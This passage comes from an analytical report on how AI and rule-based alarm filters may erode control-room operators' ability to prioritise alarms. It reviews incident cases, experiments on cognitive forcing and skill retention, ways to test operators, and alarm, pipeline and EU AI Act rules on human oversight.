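There is no sign of lost skill in this case, and training was a strength. The five pilots in the cockpit had about 72,000 flying hours between them, and each had passed a proficiency check in the previous seven weeks. The normal crew is two, and the ATSB thought that two pilots would probably have responded similarly but might have taken longer. The main difficulty was missing information. The pilots couldn't see the damaged part of the engine and had to infer the state of the fuel system. Some fuel alerts they had already dealt with also came back after they reset the system, as a procedure required.

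The case shows that people who use automatic ranking at work can still judge whether an alert is believable and whether its instructions are safe. It doesn't show whether the crew could have ranked the alerts themselves, because ECAM did that throughout. The crew also had more than an hour and a half before landing, far longer than an operator might have in a fast-moving chemical fire.

Even the order of events is partly uncertain. The cockpit recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and by the time the last engine stopped on the ground, it had recorded over the period when the crew worked through the list. The ATSB reconstructed the sequence from records of alerts and screens and from the pilots' memories.

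### Hindsight and missing cases

Investigators know the outcome, which makes some signals look clearer than they were at the time. Enbridge's analysts received an average of 1.6 to 4.2 calls about leak alarms per 12-hour shift, or roughly 1,200 to 3,100 a year. Almost none of these calls could have been about a major rupture. An analyst judging an alarm during a planned shutdown had good reason to expect a harmless explanation.

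Some of the criticism still holds despite this objection. By 5 a.m. the staff had pumped oil for nearly an hour, most of it had not arrived, and the pressure beyond Marshall had barely risen. They could have seen that something was wrong without knowing that the pipe had burst. A fairer test would be to give similar operators the same screens, mixed with records of harmless column separations, and count how many stop the line, rather than ask whether an alarm looks obvious afterwards.

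Claims about what would have prevented an accident should also be treated with caution. NERC's argument about the lost line seems sound, but it depends on FirstEnergy's operators looking at the right screen and acting on what they saw.

Studying only accidents also leaves out the occasions when the same behaviour did no harm. Even if eight out of ten accidents happened in control rooms with filters, those rooms could still have a lower accident rate. If 95 of every 100 control rooms had a filter, the rate in those rooms would be only about a fifth of the rate in the others. Investigators can't learn the share of control rooms with filters from accident reports. The reports also leave out operators who have lost much of their skill but never faced an emergency that exposed it, and upsets that a filter helped a crew to stop early.

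Qantas Flight 32 has the opposite bias, since it is well known partly for how well the crew did. Comparing that flight with the Marshall spill can suggest which habits help, such as checking a doubtful alert against other evidence, but it can't show how often those habits succeed.

Companies could collect better evidence by recording every period when an alarm filter fails or is down for maintenance, including those that pass without incident. If they also kept scores from regular simulator exercises, investigators could check the earlier results of an operator involved in an accident.

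## Ways to keep the skill, and the evidence for each

Most plants that install an alarm filter will keep it, so operators need a way to keep ranking alarms themselves while software does most of the ranking. Nobody appears to have tested whether any measure preserves operators' ability to rank alarms over months or years. Researchers have tried repairs and retrievable alarms on alarm systems, but they counted alarms or scored crews while the filter was running. Support for the other measures comes from different kinds of work.

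| Measure | Source of the evidence | Tested on alarm prioritisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the causes of needless alarms | Cruise ships | Only for the number of alarms |
| Hide alarms without deleting them | Nuclear simulators | Only for short-term performance and preference |
| Rank first, then see the software's ranking | X-ray diagnosis and food choices | No |
| Practise in a simulator without a working filter | Start-up of a simulated wastewater plant | No |
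| Schedule ordinary work without the filter | Airline flying | No |
| Test the skill regularly | Signal detection theory and a mathematical model | No |

### Repairing the causes of needless alarms

If a faulty sensor keeps setting off an alarm, a filter can hide the alarm or an engineer can replace the sensor. Replacing the sensor reduces the number of alarms without having a program filter the rest, and operators should lose little useful practice.

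The best figures come from ships. Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) draws on more than 40 million alarm events from 11 vessels. According to Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025), one large cruise ship averaged 105 alarms an hour, but engineering officers had estimated 22. Observers noted 42 alarms as a cruise ship left port, and the watchkeeper silenced 34 of them as repeating, irrelevant or illogical.

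On one large cruise ship, Lloyd's Register and the crew investigated the ten most frequent alarms. They cut the total by 21% in the first week, equivalent to 101,925 fewer alarms over six months, and lessons from the ship led to a further 27% cut. Marine Link's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026) puts the overall reduction at almost 50% in six months. Engineers corrected valve installations, replaced faulty sensors and tuned existing systems, without new technology. A case study of another cruise ship found that the same approach could cut alarms by 32% in a week.

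If 101,925 alarms were 21% of the total, the ship had been producing about 485,000 in six months, or 110 an hour. Halving that rate still leaves about 55 an hour, well above the benchmark of 30. Repairs also do little about the flood that follows a real fault. One ship's peak was 4,691 alarms in ten minutes, and no crew could sort even half that many. A filter may therefore still be useful at a plant that has made all the repairs, though perhaps only during floods.

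Lloyd's Register counted alarms and did not test how well crews ranked them. There was also no comparison ship, so a quieter route or season could explain part of the drop in alarms. The work mainly required the crew's time and determination from senior managers.

Removing alarms, rather than repairing them, may take away cues that operators use. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) warns that an alarm which duplicates other information may have become part of how operators understand the plant. For example, an alarm that comes up early may prompt them to check for other symptoms of a particular fault. This concern applies much less to repairs, because a repaired sensor still sets off its alarm when the condition is real. Engineers can address the concern by asking operators how they use an alarm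 before removing it.

The Energy Institute also points out that the most important alarms tend to be the rarest. A team that works through only the ten most frequent alarms may never check whether operators can understand a critical alarm and have enough time to act on it.

### Keeping hidden alarms within reach

Operators in the nuclear simulator trials preferred alarms to be hidden but retrievable rather than deleted. Many also relied on the tiles when there were a lot of alarms, which gives some support to keeping key alarms in fixed places. The usual target, which the Energy Institute takes from EEMUA's guide, is about 20 critical alarms in a whole system, few enough to fit on a small permanent panel that the filter does not affect.

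The software should also give a reason for hiding each alarm, preferably one that operators can check. They can check "Hidden because pump B is off" by looking at pump B, but they have no way to check "Low relevance score". Written rules can supply checkable reasons more easily than a machine-learning system can. Relying on reasons alone would be unwise, though, because explanations did little to help clinicians who received biased AI advice.

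The list of hidden alarms should include those that people have silenced. During the cruise ship's departure, the system recorded 106 alarms, 64 more than the observers noted. Some of those 64 came up at the same moment as other alarms. The watchkeeper had silenced some earlier without acknowledging them, which stopped them from sounding again. Lloyd's Register regards this as suppression in effect, and it left no reason on the screen for the next watch.

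Busy operators may not open the list, so a short review after each upset could help. The crew would read the full list in time order and pick out any hidden alarm that would have changed what they did. At two seconds an alarm, 200 alarms would take less than seven minutes. The review would also give operators feedback on alarms they never saw at the time.

Reading a list may still be too passive to maintain the skill. People who used a flight-planning aid lost some of their ability to plan without it, so the review would probably work better if operators had to predict the next alarm before seeing it.

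### Ranking before the software does

Designers can also have the operator choose which alarm matters most before seeing the software's ranking. Researchers call this design "cognitive forcing" because it makes people think before they can rely on the advice. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) lists four versions, in which people have to ask for the advice, make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds, or work from an explanation without a recommendation.

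Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs of this kind on 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient that contributed the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave the right advice 75% of the time. When it picked the wrong ingredient, 64% of people with ordinary AI advice followed it, compared with 48% of those with a forcing design. The forcing designs also raised the share who found the right ingredient in these cases from 8% to 27%.

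However, people without AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing reduced the harm from bad advice but left much of it. Across all the questions, people did about equally well with forcing and with ordinary advice, and better with either than alone. They found the forcing designs more complex to use. The results combine three designs, only one of which asked people for their own answer first, though the researchers found no significant differences between the designs.

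In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the answer-first approach on 19 veterinary radiologists, who each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, while the other eight had to record their own diagnoses first. When the AI flagged a finding, those who diagnosed first agreed with it 65% of the time, compared with 71% for the others. If the order had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time.

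Committing to an answer first helped radiologists when the AI was wrong and hurt them when it was right. On the findings where experts disagree least, those who committed first were right in 66% of the cases the AI got wrong, compared with 62% for the others. In the cases the AI got right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the others. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 90% for those who committed first and 91% for the others.

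The main problem was that the eight radiologists who committed first rarely changed their minds. They revised only 70 of 10,560 findings, or about 5% of those where they had disagreed with the AI. The AI alone was 94% accurate and, judging from the figures, was right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) suggests one reason may be that experts pay less attention to advice after they have put effort into their own answer. In a control room, this could add to cognitive lockup, making an operator who has publicly chosen the wrong alarm slower to accept a correction.

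Evidence is mixed on whether committing first takes longer. Both groups of radiologists averaged about 190 seconds an image, but times varied so much that the study could have missed a difference of a minute. *From Evidence to Decision* lists extra time and lower trust as recognised drawbacks of forcing designs. The radiologists who committed first rated the AI as less useful. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, which would be a bad habit in a control room.

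None of these experiments later tested how well people did without the AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) did so with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help solved 3.42 items a minute once it was gone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. But people chose whether to ask, so those who found the puzzles hard may have asked more often.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people left less of their thinking to an AI assistant when the interface gave them feedback meant to make them reflect on how they were using it. It also notes that no earlier study had tested interfaces designed to improve people's later performance without AI. The evidence that committing to an answer before seeing the AI's preserves a skill is therefore mostly the general finding that people learn by making an effort.

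A control room could ask operators to choose only which alarm to deal with first, instead of ranking them all. On a calm shift, the software would show the alarms at once but hold back its ranking for up to 20 seconds while the operator chose. Doing this 12 times in a 12-hour shift would take at most four minutes. During an alarm flood, the software would show its ranking immediately.

These choices would also leave a useful record. The X-ray interface in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) logs which features a person sees, their diagnosis and their confidence before it shows the AI's result, so researchers can separate independent judgement from later revision. Control-room engineers could build a similar log, but it could understate operators' skill, because an operator who knows that the answer will arrive in 20 seconds may not try very hard.

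### Simulator drills without a working filter

Drills let operators practise at no risk to the plant. The closest evidence on how to run them comes from Annette Kluge's group at Ruhr University Bochum, which studies how people retain process-control skills. *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) reports three experiments, each with 80 engineering students. The students spent two hours learning to start up a simulated wastewater plant while also checking the level of one tank every 50 seconds. A week later, three-quarters of them had a refresher of about 30 minutes. A week after that, everyone started the plant again without help.

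Students in the practice group repeated the start-up four times and could consult the manual. Those in the test group did it once from memory, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them. A third group rehearsed on a computer by putting the steps in order and finding errors in a written sequence, but never ran the plant. The table shows the average mistakes at the final start-up, as a percentage of the number possible.

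| Start-up task | Practice | Test | Rehearsal | No refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of steps | 26% | 39% | 42% | 53% |
| Later steps depend on temperatures | 35% | 60% | 60% | 67% |
| Two sequences at once | 35% | 48% | 43% | 64% |

Some of these skills faded quickly. On the fixed-order task, students without a refresher made 11% of the possible mistakes at the end of training and 53% two weeks later. The practice group's mistake rate rose from 20% to 26%. Across the three experiments combined, refreshers reduced mistakes, and practice reduced them more than a test did.

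The task whose later steps depended on temperatures is the most like handling alarms, because students had to read the state of the plant before acting. Refreshers overall did not significantly reduce mistakes on this task, although practice did better than a test. The groups differed more in how much gas they purified. Students who had only rehearsed produced less than one litre on average, compared with 106 litres after practice and 160 after a test. This is a reason to doubt that operators can keep their skill at ranking alarms by discussing old alarm lists in a classroom.

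The practice group made four attempts and the test group only one, so the advantage of practice may come from the number of attempts. Frank and Kluge suggest that a single test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time, but in these experiments all three kinds of refresher took about half an hour. The students were also novices, the gaps lasted weeks, and a start-up procedure has a known right answer, all of which is very different from an experienced operator facing an unfamiliar upset.

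Pressure may affect some parts of the job more than others. Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019), in *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, gave 76 students a similar start-up task two weeks after training. Half of them first went through a mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of an unfriendly panel. Refresher training improved performance. Stress made students worse at checking the tank level but did not reduce the plant's output. Operators also have to keep checking without a prompt if they are to notice that an expected alarm hasn't come. Drills should therefore include phone calls, visitors and a manager who wants the plant running again.

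Trials with industrial staff are rarer. Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025), in *What should I do now?*, gave 24 trainee chemical technicians refresher training in virtual reality and found fewer errors and faster responses in emergency scenarios. The kind of exercise may matter most for newcomers. In a summary of a research review, Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2022) reports that less experienced employees gain more from practical exercises than from mental repetition alone. Recruits who have only worked with filtered alarms would probably need the most simulator time.

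None of these experiments included an alarm filter, so plants would have to design that part of the drill themselves. They need at least three versions, because each exercises a different ability:

- With the filter openly switched off, operators have to rank every alarm themselves.
- With the filter running but wrong, the real cause sits far down the list, and operators have to notice that the top alarm doesn't explain the plant's readings.
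- With the filter silently dead, no alarms appear while pressures and temperatures drift, as at FirstEnergy, and operators have to question the silence.

The filter should work properly in most drills, and crews shouldn't know beforehand when it will fail. If it failed in every drill, operators would learn to distrust it only in the simulator. The faults also need to vary, because the tests of airline pilots suggested that practice on a few familiar failures may not prepare people for others. When a plant can't easily remove alarms, the Energy Institute suggests training operators to recognise the alarm patterns of particular upsets. This is useful for foreseen events, but the training also needs some scenarios that match no pattern.

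Simulator practice requires time on the simulator and replacement staff for each shift. Smaller plants may have no simulator, but they could replay old alarm logs on a spare screen. A replay can't respond to what the operator does, so operators would practise ranking alarms but not the actions that follow.

### Scheduled work without the filter

Operators could also work all or part of some ordinary shifts with the filter off. The best-known precedent is in aviation. Gan and Gan recount that in January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to include manual flying in normal operations and training. It cited an increase in manual handling errors and said that continuous use of automation doesn't reinforce manual flying skills. A working group of government and industry specialists made a similar recommendation that September.

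Some evidence suggests that recent practice matters. In a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, cited by Gan and Gan, the amount of recent flying was a better predictor of how well pilots flew a precision approach by hand than total experience or time since flight school. The researchers didn't assign pilots to practise, though, so the better pilots may have flown more. The Polish colonoscopy study points the other way, since the doctors' unaided detection rate fell even though they still worked without AI much of the time.

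In 2016, government auditors found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient at manual flying and had limited means of finding out how often they did it. A control room could easily avoid this weakness in the FAA's advice by having its alarm system log every minute that an operator works without the filter. Legal minimums for shifts worked aren't a substitute for these records, because an operator can meet them with the filter on all the time.

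The serious objection is that working without the filter on a live plant adds risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that crews mishandle 1% of upsets with the filter, 2% in scheduled periods without it and 20% when it fails unexpectedly, and that it is down unexpectedly 1% of the time. Working without it for one hour in 12 would raise the overall rate of mishandling by about 0.08 percentage points. To offset this, the practice would have to cut mishandling during unexpected failures from 20% to below about 12%.

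An hour's practice without the filter is easier to justify in calm periods, when the alarm-rate experiments suggest that a filter helps least. One operator could work from the full list while a colleague keeps the filtered one, and the filter could return automatically when the alarm rate rises. Plants shouldn't schedule this practice during start-up, shutdown or major maintenance.

Under these precautions, operators would learn how alarms develop on ordinary days, with real feedback from the plant, but would get no experience of alarm floods. Scheduled unfiltered work and simulator drills are therefore poor substitutes for each other. An intensive-care unit may have no period calm enough for unfiltered work and would have to rely mostly on drills.

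### Testing the skill and deciding how much to keep

A plant needs a test to know whether any of this is working. Kendall's tau, the score for how closely an operator's ranking matches the experts', works for short lists too. Suppose the experts rank five alarms in this order: low cooling flow, high reactor temperature, high reactor pressure, high water in a sump, blocked air filter. These five alarms make ten pairs to compare.

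An operator who starts with the temperature and the pressure and puts the low flow third agrees with the experts on eight of the ten pairs and scores (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. An operator who leaves the low flow until last but otherwise follows the experts' order agrees on six pairs and scores (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2.

The score doesn't distinguish serious mistakes from minor ones. An operator who correctly starts with the low flow, but swaps temperature with pressure and the sump with the air filter, also scores 0.6, although these mistakes matter much less. The test should therefore record how long the operator takes to reach the first critical alarm as well. Another weakness is that an operator can score well by guessing. Of the 120 possible orders of five alarms, 14 score 0.6 or better, so someone who guessed would do that well about 12% of the time. Averaging over ten scenarios would make this very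 unlikely.

Experts may not agree on the right order of alarms. The 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the deliberately difficult X-rays used by Fogliato and colleagues agreed with one another only weakly. Control-room experts should therefore rank the alarms separately, and the test should count only the pairs whose order most of them agree on.

A third measurement is whether operators notice a missing alarm. The simulator would leave out an expected alarm in some scenarios and include every expected alarm in others. Gan and Gan recommend a standard measure of sensitivity, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. An operator who reports 70% of missing alarms, and wrongly reports a missing alarm in 10% of normal scenarios, has a d′ of about 1.8. If the figures a year later are 50% and 3%, d′ is about 1.9. The operator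 reports fewer missing alarms because they have become more reluctant to report one, and retraining them in diagnosis would not address that.

Such tests need many cases. Gan and Gan estimate that 100 cases with an error and 100 without would give a d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. No operator could get through 200 full simulator scenarios, so plants would have to use short exercises or combine results from several crews.

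The results can help a plant decide how much skill is worth paying for. In Gan and Gan's model, practice is worthwhile when the harm it prevents exceeds its cost. Long outages of the checker make practice more worthwhile than short ones, even if the total time lost is the same, because a long outage leaves more time to use rebuilt skill. In their example, the checker is unavailable 20% of the time. If each period's outage is independent of the last, an organisation that bears less than 6.1% of the harm from its errors never pays for any training. If outages tend to persist, that threshold falls to 3.4%.

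An organisation also keeps less skill when it bears less of the harm. With a checker of middling quality, an organisation that bears all the harm still detects 50% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 23% for one that bears 30% of the harm. If a plant's neighbours would suffer from an explosion or spill, the plant's own accounts will therefore understate the value of practice.

A plant could instead require operators to keep a minimum level of skill, such as being able to detect at least half of the specified errors whenever the filter fails. In the same example, this minimum adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because the organisation would keep that much skill anyway. With the best checker, it raises total costs by about 15%. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that a minimum adds most to costs where the filter is most reliable.

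Crews need the minimum skill before a failure, since retraining takes time. Suppose skill declines by 10% a month without practice and retraining first takes effect in the fourth month, after three monthly declines. Crews would then have to start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times the required skill to avoid falling below the minimum before retraining took effect. They wouldn't need this margin for an outage of a few hours, but they might if the plant had to withdraw a faulty AI model for months.

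Some organisations need much less of the skill than others. Gan and Gan note that the required reserve can be small or even zero if an organisation can safely delay its decisions, suspend the service or use a second, independent check. A chemical plant that can shut down safely whenever its filter fails might spend its money on making that shutdown reliable. A hospital can't suspend patient care, so its nurses need to be able to rank alarms at any hour.

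## What regulators and standards require

Rules for control rooms cover alarms in much more detail than they cover operators' skill. An inspector can often find out which alarms a plant has suppressed and for how long. But no rule or standard discussed here appears to require the plant to check whether its operators could rank alarms without the software.

### Standards for alarm systems and control-room design

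The main alarm standards are ISA-18.2, from 2016, and its international counterpart IEC 62682, revised in 2022. EEMUA 191 is a guide that covers many of the same topics. Companies have to follow these documents only where a regulator, a contract or their own policy makes them binding.

ISA-18.2 recognises three kinds of suppression. An operator can "shelve" an alarm for a limited time, the control system can suppress it automatically under conditions that engineers have set, or staff can take it out of service, for example during a repair. Operators should be able to call up a list of the alarms suppressed in each way. An AI filter that hides alarms is closest to the automatic kind. But if it relies on a score that a model recalculates every few seconds, engineers can't write down in advance when an alarm will be hidden, as they can for a low-flow alarm that disappears when its pump is off.

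The usual target for the share of alarms at each priority level is a recommendation, and it applies to the priorities that engineers configure. A filter could show operators the alarms in a very different order without changing those priorities, so the plant would still meet the target.

ISA-18.2 also covers refresher training and training on new or changed alarms. Both deal with the plant's existing alarm system, so a plant could do all of this training with the filter running.

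In the US nuclear industry, NRC staff check control-room designs against O'Hara and Fleger's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700, 2020). The NRC has long advised designers to delete an alarm only if it has no significance for operations, and to let operators call up suppressed alarms. Its simulator experiment with the Loviisa crews helped to develop and check that advice. A companion guide for NRC reviewers divides an applicant's human-factors work into twelve elements, including developing a training programme. Both documents cover designs and programmes, while separate regulations cover licensing exams for individual operators.

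### Pipeline control rooms

US pipeline companies have legal duties on both alarms and training. One aim of the federal rule, according to the Federal Register's *Pipeline Safety Control Room Management/Human Factors* (2009), is to make it more likely that control-room operators have the knowledge, skills and abilities to help prevent accidents. *Control room management*, in the online federal code (eCFR), sets out the current requirements for pipelines carrying oil and other hazardous liquids, including several that involve regular checks.

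| What the company must do | How often | What it could reveal about unaided ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Identify safety-related points that gave false alarms, or whose alarms staff inhibited for longer than the work required | Monthly | Nothing directly |
| Monitor workload, so that controllers have time to analyse alarms and react | Yearly | Whether controllers have time to use their judgement |
| Test any backup control system | Yearly | A good deal, if the backup has no filter and controllers handle real or simulated alarms on it |
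| Test the communication plan for running the pipeline by hand | Yearly | Little, because the test is about communication |

The monthly check would catch an alarm that somebody switched off for a repair and forgot to restore, but it might miss an AI filter that hides an alarm for only two minutes during an upset.

Companies must also train controllers to respond to abnormal conditions that are likely to occur together or in sequence, and give them a working knowledge of the pipeline. This is close to training in prioritisation. However, companies may teach controllers to recognise abnormal conditions with either a simulator or a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an event. The wastewater experiments give reason to doubt that tabletop exercises are enough.

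The rule was less than eight months old when the pipeline burst at Marshall in July 2010, and none of its compliance deadlines had passed. Two of the current requirements address weaknesses that the spill exposed. Companies must define the authority and qualifications of anyone who can direct or overrule a controller, and since January 2018 they have had to train controllers alongside the people they work with. The first requirement might no longer fit if a company replaced its leak analyst with an AI system, because the rule was written to cover people.

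### Guidance on AI from nine agencies

The clearest official warning about loss of skill is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it on 3 December 2025 with eight other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps and power lines.

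The agencies name two risks of depending on AI. Operators may miss critical safety information that the AI misses, and they may lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand or without the AI. The first is automation bias or a fault in the filter, and the second is skill decay. The agencies don't measure either risk, and they discuss manual skills in general rather than the ranking of alarms.

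The agencies recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. The Qantas crew did something similar when they opened the hydraulic screens to check a doubtful alert. The agencies also want companies to be able to return to manual control or conventional automation, and to decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must be before they do so.

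That fallback makes operators' skill more important. If a company turns off an unreliable alarm filter during an upset, operators face the full list when they have least time to read it. The agencies recommend that staff maintain their competence alongside the AI, but don't suggest how often to test that competence or what standard to expect. The US National Security Agency, one of the nine, summarised the main recommendations when it announced the document (NSA, 2025). Its summary included human involvement in critical decisions and fail-safe mechanisms but didn't mention keeping up manual skills.

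The agencies also argue that keeping a person involved in decisions keeps that person trained. Volz's flight-planning results suggest this is too optimistic if the person only approves what the AI proposes.

CISA and its partners also advise companies to negotiate contracts that let them turn AI features on and off. Otherwise, a plant might need its supplier's agreement to run a drill with the filter off.

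The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. It is unclear whether this covers a model that summarises an alarm flood and names the likely cause. The operator still decides what to do, but may have time to read only the summary.

All of this is voluntary. The document states that it imposes no requirements and doesn't override existing law.

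### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must provide these systems in a way that enables overseers to understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the systems safely. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names. These duties apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

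Operators can't disregard a filter's decision to delete an alarm if they don't know the alarm existed. A high-risk filter that removes alarms entirely would therefore be hard to reconcile with Article 14, but one that keeps them on a list could comply more easily.

A supplier might satisfy much of Article 14 with a warning in the manual, a button that shows every alarm and another that turns the filter off. An operator who had never learned to rank alarms could use both buttons and still not know which alarm to deal with first.

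Article 26 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains the duty most relevant to operators' skill. It requires organisations that use the AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A regulator could reasonably argue that someone competent to oversee an alarm filter must be able to work without it, but the article doesn't define competence that way or require a test of it.

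### Which alarm filters would count as high-risk

Many alarm filters may fall outside these duties. The Act lists AI as high-risk when it serves as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It doesn't list chemical plants, ships or oil pipelines under critical infrastructure. AI in some regulated products can also be high-risk by a separate route, which may matter for hospital alarms.

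The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would narrow the category further. It would include only systems used by organisations that a member state has officially identified as critical. It would exclude AI used solely for cybersecurity, and therefore most alert triage in security operations centres. It would also exclude systems that only inform or support staff without directly protecting people or property.

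An alarm filter could be on either side of that last distinction. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples from electricity grids that are hard to tell apart.

| AI system | High-risk, in the Commission's draft view? |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check | No |
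| Warns the control centre of a coming outage, as one of several safeguards | No |

One of the Commission's several reasons for excluding the outage warnings is that a false warning doesn't itself cause an outage. That is sensible for a program that only adds warnings, but an alarm filter can also hide true ones.

The definition of a safety component could support a stricter view. The amended law, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes components whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A filter that hid a gas leak alarm would seem to fit this definition. Under the draft, companies should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. There would therefore be a better case for excluding a filter that leaves a separate, complete alarm panel in place than one that replaces the panel.

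A company can't avoid the high-risk category just by having a person check the output. The Act exempts some AI that only prepares material for a human decision, but under the draft guidelines this exemption doesn't cover a component of a high-risk system if the component's output materially influences the decision. A ranking that determines which alarms operators read first probably has that influence.

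These interpretations could change because the European Commission published the draft guidelines in May 2026, before legislators amended the definition of a safety component in July. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) notes that the guidelines aren't binding but that regulators will probably use them as a benchmark.

The duties don't apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the law came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for AI in critical infrastructure will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months after the Act's general start date. Rules for AI in regulated products will follow on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that European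 standards bodies twice missed deadlines for the technical standards companies need. They published the first, on quality management, in October 2026.

### Should employers have to test operators without the filter?

Regulators could come close to requiring employers to test operators if they interpreted existing rules strictly. A pipeline inspector could ask how a company knows that its controllers can recognise abnormal conditions when the filter is down, and an EU regulator could ask how an employer knows that an overseer is competent. But employers would still have a lot of freedom to decide what counts as a good answer.

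The case for an explicit duty is strongest where a mistake would harm other people, because Gan and Gan's model suggests that employers pay for less practice in those cases. Testing operators would also let managers detect a decline in skill before the filter failed.

The pipeline rule already requires companies to test their backup control systems every year, which is a precedent for testing whether operators can rank alarms without the filter. If a company plans for operators to rank the alarms themselves when the filter fails, the operators are the backup, and it seems inconsistent not to test them too.

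The test need not take much of operators' time. At a plant with 30 operators who each work 1,800 hours a year, an annual two-hour exercise would take 60 of their 54,000 hours, or about 0.1%. The plant would also need trainers, scenarios, shift cover and perhaps a simulator.

The main objection to a compulsory test of operators' own ability to prioritise alarms is that nobody has shown that alarm filters reduce that ability. The test could also take simulator time away from emergency drills whose value is better established, and plants that can safely shut down when the filter fails may not need it.

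A pass mark would be hard to justify. Researchers haven't established what score on a ranking test predicts good performance in a real upset. One short exercise is also too unreliable a basis for deciding whether somebody keeps their job. If their jobs depended on it, operators would have good reason to practise only the kinds of upset that usually appear in the test.

It would make more sense to apply the duty to any software that hides or re-ranks a large share of alarms than to AI alone. Hand-written rules can hide just as many alarms, so companies could avoid the test by choosing an older kind of filter that takes away the same practice at prioritising.

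Regulators could avoid most of these problems by requiring sites to measure how well operators prioritise alarms without the filter, but not setting a pass mark. They could limit the requirement to sites where operators are expected to take over if the filter fails and where a mistake could harm the public. Each site would test its operators once a year with the filter off and report anonymous results.

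Combining the results would make them much more informative. With 30 operators tested a year apart, a plant would have an 80% chance of detecting an average fall of about half the standard deviation of individual operators' changes in score. With 300 operators at ten similar plants, the detectable fall would be about a sixth of a standard deviation at best. The plants would have to use comparable scenarios, and some would need to have no filter so that regulators could distinguish its effects from those of other changes. Regulators could drop the duty if scores had not fallen after several years, but would have a sound basis for setting a minimum if scores fell faster at plants with filters.
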